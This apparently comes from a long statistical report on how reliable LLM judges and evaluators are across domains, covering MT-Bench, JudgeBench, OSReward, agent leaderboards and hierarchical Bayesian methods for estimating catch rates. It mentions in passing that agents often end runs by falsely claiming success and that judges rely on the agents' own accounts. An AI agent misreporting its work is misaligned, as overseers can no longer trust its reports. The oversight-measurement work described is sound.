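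Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average and each has a standard error of about 0.015. Llama 3.3 70B in 5th place and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15th are only 0.03 apart. On JudgeBench, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Llama 3.3 70B by 0.37, about five times the standard error of the difference. Someone who relied on MT-Bench would therefore miss a large difference in how well the two judges recognise a correct answer.

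Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The narrow range on MT-Bench probably comes from its labels, because even an excellent judge cannot match every expert when experts disagree about which answer is better.

Norman and colleagues also measured the judges' consistency, which requires no gold labels. They showed most of the judges each pair in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. It rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o mini, but fell from about 4% to 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at most one is right, so at least 19% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on JudgeBench must have been wrong, regardless of label quality. Harder cases can explain why most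 judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, but the judges also differ in how well they handle such cases.

The judges ran with built-in reasoning off or minimal, which may have lowered their scores most on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems.

### Why three benchmarks cannot predict a fourth

As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B had a raw agreement with the gold labels of 84.1% on MT-Bench (leaving out ties), 66.4% on JudgeBench and 89.2% on RewardBench. With three domains, the Higgins formula has only one degree of freedom, and the 95% prediction interval for the model's agreement in a new domain runs from about 0.01% to more than 99.99%.

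The other conventions give intervals of 11% to 99% with two degrees of freedom and 46% to 96% with a normal distribution, so with three domains the interval's width depends mostly on the convention.

Using the other 20 judges to build a prior for the spread would not help much, because all 541,000 judgments come from the same three benchmarks. If those benchmarks happen to be unusually alike or unusually different, all 21 estimates will be off in the same direction.

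*RewardBench 2* has six domains. In five of them, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, "ties", has several correct answers and its own scoring rule. The next table shows scores for the leading reward model in the paper and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge.

| Domain | Items | Source of the gold labels | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
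|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLMs agreeing | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Checking programs | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human annotators | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Off-topic answers made on purpose | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Unweighted mean | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

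The Skywork model has the higher mean, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better choice for a developer who needs a judge for mathematics, where it leads by 12 points. For the Skywork model, a random-effects analysis of the five domains scored by accuracy gives a prediction interval from about 6% to 99.9%. The lower limit is far below the accuracy of guessing, so the interval excludes almost no realistic value.

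Some of these differences clearly come from the evaluator. The benchmark's developers trained their own reward models on two collections of preference data. One collection helped most with focus and safety, the other with factuality. The test items and labels stayed the same, so the training data must have caused the change. Yang and colleagues found that model size also affected some tests more than others. Accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 68% with the 32-billion-parameter version. On PandaLM, a broader set, it went from 78% to 77%.

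### Same judge, same texts, different labels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the same scores from one AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with two sets of human ratings. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

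Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so random carelessness does not explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. A judge 64 times larger than the smallest one agreed much better with the experts (0.55 compared with 0.13 on average) but barely better with the crowdworkers (0.04 compared with 0.03).

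Crowdworkers and experts seem to have been rating different things. The crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it. Narayanan could not find out why. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also had a second round, in which they saw each other's first scores. This is only one dataset, but if a benchmark used crowdworkers for summaries and experts for another task, it could show a large difference between domains that had nothing to do with the AI judge.

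Disagreement among human annotators also limits how high a judge can score. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. Their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators' scores. But the annotators barely agreed on how comprehensive an answer was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). At that level, even a perfect judge of comprehensiveness would correlate at only about 0.48 with the annotators' average. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence either way about whether the judges can be trusted with this work.

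Yang and colleagues' best judge had a kappa of 0.75 on PandaLM, well below the human kappa of 0.92. On a set of technical support answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62 and people had only 0.56, so those labels make it hard to tell good judges apart.

AI judges can agree closely with humans when the task is easy to check. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests how fully models recall obscure knowledge, used GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, as its judge. The judge gave the same three-way verdict as human annotators on 90% to 93% of responses, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. It put its own rate of complete recall 2.0 points above the human figure, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points above for the three other models it judged, which is a small difference. Results from one task do not show whether the newer judge's reliability varies less across domains than that of older judges.

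The answer format matters too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) took items from several benchmarks, rewrote them in controlled ways and checked whether four judges still gave the expected verdict. The judges' average scores ranged from 61% to 79% on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, and from 37% to 53% on student essays marked from 1 to 6. An exact match is harder on a six-point scale. In one of the essay tests, GPT-4o gave the expected mark 77% of the time and was off by one mark the rest of the time, which most users would consider good marking.

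Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording, but their essay results do not support this well. Judges gave the expected mark to 35% to 53% of essays with altered spacing or indentation, but also to only 38% of exact copies, so the formatting may have made no difference. The effect is clearer on HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, where the figures were 50% to 62% for altered formatting and 68% for exact copies. Each benchmark contributed only 10 to 16 original items, so these percentages are rough.

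### A hard subset with more failures

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on the work of computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs by clicking and typing. The judge reads the agent's actions and stated reasoning, sees the last five screenshots and decides whether the agent completed its task. The benchmark has 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and the agent failed in 57% of them. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

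OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 runs, 70% of them failures, drawn mostly from those disputed cases. In the table, failed runs are the bad outputs, and rejecting a run counts as flagging it.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Accuracy, hard runs (%) | Catch rate, hard runs (%) | False-alarm rate, hard runs (%) | Balanced accuracy, hard runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 30.2 | 69.7 |
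| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 9.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 77.3 | 69.8 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 50.2 |
| Rejecting every run | 56.8 | 69.7 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets. However, rejecting every hard run would have matched its 69.7% accuracy on them, because 198 of the 284 were failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the hard runs, but GPT-5.2 rejected 77% of failures and 70% of successes, so its verdict provides very little information. Three open-weight Qwen3-VL judges caught fewer than 10% of the hard failures.

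The two rates can separate the effect of harder cases from the effect of more failures. Suppose each judge kept its hard-run rates but faced the full benchmark's mix of 43% successes and 57% failures. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy would be about 43%, so harder cases account for 26 points of its 38-point drop and the change in mix accounts for the other 12. GPT-5.2 would score 57% instead of 63%, so the extra failures raised its score by 6 points. The mix makes no difference for Claude Opus 4.8, because it is about equally accurate on successes and failures.

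Some labels may be wrong in a subset of disputed cases. Senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for the hard subset and corrected 18 labels, or about 5%. If as many errors remained after that check, they could account for at most about 5 of the 20 points that Claude Opus 4.8 lost, so most of the drop is due to difficulty.

Sun and colleagues selected these runs for being hard, so the 69.7% does not predict performance in any real deployment, and pooling it with results from ordinary domains would be misleading. It is more useful as a stress test of whether judges accept false claims of success, since many of the runs end with the agent making one.

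The mix of classes in a test set affects correlations as well as accuracy. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Three judges had overall correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores. When prompts revealed the correct label, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that did not match and only 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did. The overall correlations are higher because they also reflect the judges' ability to tell the two groups apart. The low correlations for matching pairs may not indicate bad judging, since human annotators gave all of those pairs high scores, which left little variation to predict.

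### Which failures judges miss

On the hard runs, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on mobile. This ranking is weak evidence by itself, because only 105 of the benchmark's runs are on Windows and accuracy on each platform also depends on its share of failures. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same order on three older benchmarks, where they compared judges with human-written checking programs for each task. The best judges agreed with those programs almost 90% of the time on mobile and about 6 points less on the web, but much less often on desktop tasks. The checking programs also make mistakes, which may explain some of the lower agreement on desktop.

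Run length explains part of it. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The last five screenshots are often not enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

The hardest failures to catch were those in which the agent misread the screen, followed by those in which it clicked or typed the wrong thing. Planning mistakes were easier to catch because they are visible in the agent's written reasoning. Showing the judge three final screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7 points. Judges evidently rely on the agent's account, so they miss mistakes that the agent didn't notice.

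Sun and colleagues tried to correct this by training their own judge, OS-Shepherd-9B. Its catch rate on the hard runs rose from 14% to 58%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 34%, so balanced accuracy improved only from 56% to 62%. The training mostly made the judge more likely to reject a run, which helps users who worry more about missed failures than false alarms.

For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues took records of AI agents doing online research, changed one step or passage to introduce a specific fault, and had two annotators confirm that the fault was there. The AI judge scored the original and altered versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The best overall success rates were 45.7% for faulty reasoning, 54.5% for faulty tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report.

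| Judge | Reasoning, 140 pairs (%) | Tool use, 132 pairs (%) | Final report, 200 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

Equal scores count as misses, so these figures are not comparable with the 50% that guessing would give in a forced choice. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, but it may have given equal scores in some or all of them rather than preferring the faulty versions.

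This is the best evidence so far that judges have different strengths. Every test case is a pair with one planted fault, and all the labels come from the same procedure. Class mix and label quality therefore can't easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 26 points on reasoning but loses by 26 on tool use. Difficulty alone can't explain it either, because harder cases would lower both judges' scores. Some judges may give tied scores more often than others, but this would explain the result only if the difference varied with the type of fault.

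In tool use, GPT-5.4 detected 91% of the benchmark's "structure" faults and 37% of its "groundedness" faults, which are claims that the evidence doesn't support. The percentages imply only 11 structure cases, so the 95% interval for that detection rate is 62% to 98%. The interval for groundedness, with 54 cases, is 25% to 50%. The difference is real, but its size is very uncertain.

Changing the procedure can matter as much as changing the judge. When the judge scored only the relevant step instead of the whole record, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on process faults rose from 24% to 55%, and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 56%. However, some faults, such as a report that drifts off topic, were easier to spot with the whole record. A reliability figure therefore applies to a judge only with the instructions and inputs used in the test.

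Dev and colleagues also tested judges on records of agents handling harmful requests, after planting violations in some records and removing them from others. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm on the 16 records without violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and raised 4. With so few records, the confidence intervals for the two miss rates (14% to 56% and 4% to 36%) overlap too much to tell which judge misses more.

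### Judges make the same mistakes

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of three leading judges gained only about one point over the best of them. If their errors were independent, three judges that were each right 89% of the time would be right 97% of the time by majority vote. The top judges agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.71, compared with about 0.60 for independent errors at this accuracy, which implies that two judges are both wrong on about 4% of runs instead of 1%. Judges from different companies agreed almost as much as judges from the same one.

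A simple formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, $\rho$, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as $k$ correlated ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated. Treating the judges as independent also made differences between the systems under test look more certain than they were, and in up to 28% of comparisons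 one system appeared significantly better only because of this assumption.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 when they sampled Qwen3 models several times on LLMBar, and five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper judges called decision models and found correlated errors on most of its tests, even between products from different companies. It could not determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

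When every judge gets the same item wrong, the label may be wrong or the labellers may have disagreed, so testers should reread those items first. When LLMs supply the gold labels, as they do for factuality in RewardBench 2, a judge's measured reliability in that domain can be too high, because the benchmark counts a wrong verdict as correct if the two labelling models made the same mistake.

A panel of judges therefore does little to prevent errors in a domain where all its members are weak. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors before choosing a voting method. On 99% of runs in OSReward, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote cannot show which one. If separate tests show that the best judge varies by domain, sending each case to the best judge for its domain may work better than a vote. The developer should confirm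 each choice on new cases, because the top score among a dozen or more judges is probably partly luck.

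## Leaderboard data: how far a high average carries over to a new setting

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their mean score over a fixed set of benchmarks, usually giving each benchmark equal weight. The mean estimates how well a system would do if its work were spread evenly over those benchmarks. Someone deploying an evaluator has a different mix of cases, often including kinds that no benchmark covers.

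### A leader that loses in use

Evaluators A and B are invented. A has the catch rates from the eight-domain example, and B's catch rates all fall between A's lowest and highest.

| Domain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (%) | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 55 | 86.5 |
| B (%) | 86 | 86 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84.75 |

A ranks first by 1.75 points. Now suppose that a share $w$ of a deployment's bad outputs comes from the eighth domain and the other seven domains split the rest equally. A averages 91% over those seven and B averages 85%, so their catch rates in the deployment are

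$$A: 91 - 36w, \qquad B: 85 - 2w$$

A and B catch the same share of bad outputs when the eighth domain's share of the cases, $w$, is 6/34, or about 18%. The leaderboard's equal weights give that domain 12.5%, which is not far below. If it supplies 40% of the cases, A catches 76.6% of bad outputs and B catches 84.2%, so A misses 234 of every 1,000 and B misses 158.

The break-even share for any such pair is $g/(g+d)$, where $g$ is the leader's average advantage in the other domains and $d$ is its deficit in its weak domain. If one evaluator is ahead in every domain, no set of weights can reverse the order.

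Weighting by traffic works only for domains that someone has tested. For a new domain, the 95% prediction interval for the catch rate is 33% to 99% for A and about 82% to 87% for B, assuming each was tested on 200 bad outputs per domain. A would probably have the higher catch rate, but it has a 28% chance of falling below 80%, compared with under 1% for B. A developer who can tell which domain a case belongs to could use both, sending the eighth domain's cases to B and the rest to A. The mean catch rate would then be 90%, with all domains weighted equally.

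A's lead of 1.75 points is unreliable even with equal weights. The difference between the two evaluators ranges from 9 points in A's favour to 28 in B's, with a standard deviation of 12. If the eight domains are a sample from a wider set, the lead has a standard error of 4.4, and B could easily come first on another eight domains.

### Splitting a leaderboard's variance into parts

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, measures how much of the variation in scores would persist under different test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on nine benchmarks covering areas such as web browsing, programming and customer service. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The models ran on 13 scaffolds, the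 software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

The analysis treats the log-odds of solving a task as a sum of random effects for the benchmark, task, model, scaffold and most of their combinations. Some of these effects cannot change a ranking. A hard benchmark, for example, lowers every model's score. Rankings change when a benchmark, scaffold or task suits some models better than others, and the formula for ranking reliability includes only those terms:

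$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{BM}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{BMA}^2}{n_b n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_b n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_b n_i n_a}}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks, $n_i$ the number of tasks in each, and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the ranking would be under new conditions of the same kind. The variances below are the squares of the estimated standard deviations.

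| Term | What varies | Variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_M^2$ | Models' lasting differences in ability | 0.61 | Nothing (this is the signal) |
| $\sigma_{BM}^2$ | How well a benchmark suits a model | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
| $\sigma_{MA}^2$ | How well a scaffold suits a model | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
| $\sigma_{BMA}^2$ | How well a scaffold suits a model on one benchmark | 0.30 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
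| $\sigma_{IM}^2$ | How well a task suits a model | 0.77 | More tasks, in any benchmark |
| $\sigma_e^2$ | Everything else, including chance | 3.29 | More tasks or scaffolds |

The two largest terms shrink fastest because even a modest test has hundreds of tasks. We can put these variances into the formula to see what different uses of the same budget would achieve.

| Design | Runs per model | Ranking reliability |
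|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 450 tasks, 1 scaffold | 450 | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 4,500 tasks, 1 scaffold | 4,500 | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 150 tasks, 3 scaffolds | 450 | 0.59 |
| 9 benchmarks, 50 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 450 | 0.75 |
| 9 benchmarks, about 17 tasks each, 3 scaffolds | 450 | 0.86 |

Using ten times as many tasks from one benchmark barely improves reliability. In Hardy and colleagues' own projections, which carry the uncertainty in every variance through the calculation, reliability rises from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine at the same task budget. They also estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs over $47,000. These projections are rough because the variances are poorly known. The 95% interval for the standard deviation behind $\sigma_{BM}^2$ runs from 0.12 to 0.80.

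When Hardy and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise any of these figures by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Much of the unreliability there came from the choice of scaffold. Agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect, although the 95% interval reached 0.58.

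Reliability was far higher, at 0.935 to 0.994, for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, which people deploy instead of bare models. These coefficients estimate only how well the ranking would hold on new tasks from the same benchmark, so they are no evidence that it would hold in a new setting.

A deployer also needs to know the score, and scores carry over to a new setting less well than ranks. Benchmark difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.45 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.78 for model ability. Going from a benchmark one standard deviation easier than average to one that is one standard deviation harder lowers an average model's success rate on a typical task from 62% to 1%. Going from one standard deviation below average model ability to one above raises the success rate only from 6% to 24%.

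As an outside check, Hardy and colleagues compared two rankings of the models with results on four other benchmarks. The ranking from their model had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.79 with those results, compared with 0.46 for the ranking by plain mean score. The comparison used only 6 to 20 models per benchmark, and every interval for the difference included zero.

### The top of the table is the least stable part

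In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. Each observation was one model's score on one benchmark.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1 |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 8.6 |
| Architecture | 4.2 |
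| Deployment type (such as chat-tuned or merged) | 1.9 |
| Combinations of these | 27.3 |
| Residual | 15.0 |

Again, the benchmark matters far more to a score than anything recorded about the model. The combination of model and benchmark matters too, because one kind of model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. For example, models marked as using a chat template did better on the abilities specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on those specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Averaging the two would partly cancel the gain against the loss.

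The paper also re-ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that adjusts for who submitted each one and how it was tuned. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The adjustment removes the benefit of a contributor's training methods, which someone choosing a model wants included, so the result does not show that nearly all the leaders were there by luck. It is safer to conclude that a leaderboard can identify a strong group of models but is a poor guide to which of them is best.

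### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If scores on different benchmarks are closely related, a few results may be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to logits and fits an overall level, an offset for each model and each benchmark, and two factors that describe which models do relatively well on which benchmarks.

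When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The predicted scores ranked pairs of models correctly 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when the true gap was at least 5 points.

The prediction intervals were much wider than one would expect from the median error. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 80% would typically have a range of about 67% to 94%. The next table shows how the 80% intervals narrowed as the method was given more models' scores on the benchmark being predicted.

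| Other models' scores known | Median error (points) | Coverage of 80% interval | Median width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The intervals' coverage was almost exactly on target throughout, and most of the narrowing came by the tenth score. An interval with accurate coverage for a single unmeasured score is therefore still over 20 points wide, even when based on two thousand other scores.

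BenchPress also has the advantage that every benchmark in its data already had scores from at least eight models, while a company's own setting typically has none. The company could create some by testing several evaluators there, but if it can do that, it can test the one it plans to use.

A one-off failure like A's would be hard to foresee, because BenchPress would predict the 55% only if similar evaluators had already done badly in that domain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the method is unreliable for a model with an unusual pattern of strengths. They also note that running a benchmark can show where a model fails.

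They also tested what makes a benchmark predictable. Removing the benchmarks whose scores tracked the target's most closely made predictions worse, but removing those in the same subject category had no detectable effect. A tester choosing domains may therefore learn more about one domain from another with similar results than from another with a similar name.

### Reporting a distribution for every domain

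Hierarchical Bayesian models can produce estimates for each domain and overall at the same time. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies them to AI evaluations, whose data are usually nested. An evaluator may judge several answers to one question, with many questions in each subdomain and several subdomains in each domain. HiBayES fits a regression with an effect for each level, applies partial pooling and returns a posterior distribution for each effect (the range of plausible values given the data and the prior).

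The nesting matters because related cases provide less information than independent ones. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts and found that treating all prompts as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For an evaluator that catches 85% of 200 bad outputs, correcting for this would raise the standard error from 2.5 points to between 2.9 and 6. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods ignoring the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could make models look significantly different when they were not.

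Such models make little difference to the average. NIST, the US standards institute, found that well-specified mixed models, the non-Bayesian counterparts of HiBayES, gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods but estimated the uncertainty more efficiently.

HiBayES returns one posterior per domain, which depends on the chosen prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use a whole family of priors instead and report the highest and lowest answers. If $C_{ij}$ of $N_{ij}$ answers are correct in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, their model, HIP-LLM, is

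$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(N_{ij}, \theta_{ij}), \qquad \theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu_i\nu_i,\ (1-\mu_i)\nu_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the true success rate in the subdomain, $\mu_i$ is the expected rate in the domain, and $\nu_i$ controls how tightly the subdomain rates cluster around $\mu_i$. The user gives ranges for the priors on $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ instead of fixed values.

For example, suppose that in a single domain an evaluator catches 8 of 10 bad outputs, and the user will accept any $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ prior with both parameters between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is $(8+\alpha)/(10+\alpha+\beta)$, which ranges from 64% to 79% depending on the prior. With 160 caught out of 200, the range is 79% to 80%. A wide range means the conclusion depends more on the choice of prior than on the data.

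HIP-LLM also uses explicit traffic weights, which the user sets to match expected use, to combine subdomain results into domain results and those into an overall figure. In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of school reading tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. As the share of RACE-H questions rises from 10% to 90%, the weighted score falls from 87% to 59% for GPT-4o but only from 89% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The example illustrates the weighting but is less reliable as a description of GPT-4o, because another analysis in the same paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, which does not fit with a score of 55%.

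The model can also estimate the chance that an evaluator catches several bad outputs in a row, which matters when an overseer must not miss any. If cases are independent, an evaluator with catch rate $p$ catches the next $n$ bad outputs with probability $p^n$. In the eighth domain, B would catch ten in a row 16% of the time and A 0.3% of the time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict this calculation to separate tasks with no shared memory, so it does not cover a monitor following one long agent session.

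In a simulation where the true overall success rate was 58.6%, the methods produced similar estimates. With 100 to 1,000 cases per subdomain and weights based on dataset size, HiBayES and a simple model with no pooling both gave 57.3%, while HIP-LLM gave 57.1% to 57.5%. HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so its results in coding provide no information about an untested domain such as law. To estimate performance in an untested domain, a tester needs a model that links the domains, such as the random-effects model used to calculate a prediction interval.

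### From test-takers to evaluators

Nearly all of these data come from models solving tasks rather than judging the work of others. The same mathematics applies to evaluators if the evaluator replaces the model, and its prompt and inputs replace the scaffold. An evaluator's rank can depend on its prompt, just as a model's rank can depend on its scaffold.

Ranks probably carry over better than scores here too, since harder cases lower most evaluators' results. Claude Opus 4.8 remained the most accurate judge on the hard computer-use runs described earlier, even though its accuracy fell by 20 points. A high rank is not enough for an overseer, which also has to meet a required catch rate.

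The sizes of the variances should not be applied to judges. Test-takers' scores largely follow two factors, but judges' scores may be less regular, since some of the judges described earlier were much better at detecting faulty reasoning than faulty tool use, and others were much better at detecting faulty tool use. The apparent variation would also increase if a judge flagged outputs more readily in some domains than in others, or if the quality of the gold labels differed between domains.

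The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for LLM graders that assesses the graders while also answering the main research question. No study has yet tested many evaluators, with several prompts each, in ten or more domains. Such a study would be easier to complete than an agent leaderboard because all the evaluators can judge the same stored outputs, whereas agents must attempt every task afresh, which is expensive and leaves many combinations untested. From the results, testers could estimate separate variances for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

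### When the mean is enough

One advantage of a mean is its precision. With 200 bad outputs in each of eight domains, B's catch rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points in any one domain, but the standard error of its mean catch rate is only 0.9 points. Means can also be compared between evaluators tested on the same cases, and calculating them doesn't require agreement on a model or a prior.

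*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers means to medians because a mean reflects extreme results that a median hides. A's median is 91%. If A caught nothing in the eighth domain, its median would not change, but its mean would fall to about 80%.

The mean is often adequate for choosing a general-purpose judge to compare chatbots or filter training data, because mistakes in such work are usually spread over many cases and a moderate error in one domain does limited harm. It is a sound basis for the choice if one judge leads in nearly every domain, or if each judge's results vary too little between domains to matter in use. B meets the second condition because all its domain results are within 1.75 points of its mean, but A's result in the eighth domain is 31.5 points below its mean.

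## Meta-analyses of AI graders and screeners

Meta-analyses have pooled studies of two kinds of AI evaluator: graders that mark students' writing, and screeners that pick out relevant papers for a literature review. Both usually judge work written by people rather than AI systems, so their error rates may differ from those of LLM judges. The meta-analyses still show how much an evaluator's reliability can vary from task to task, and how researchers report that variation.

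### Quadratic weighted kappa

Marks are ordered, so giving 0 to an answer worth 2 is a worse mistake than giving it 1. Ordinary kappa counts the two mistakes equally. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure for graders, weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that a person marked $i$ and the AI grader marked $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated.

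Suppose a person marks 100 answers, scoring 40 of them 0, 20 of them 1 and 40 of them 2. Two AI graders each match the person on 80 answers and give each score as often as the person did. The first grader is off by one point in all 20 of its errors, and the second is off by two points in all 20. Both have an ordinary kappa of 0.69, but the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.88 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

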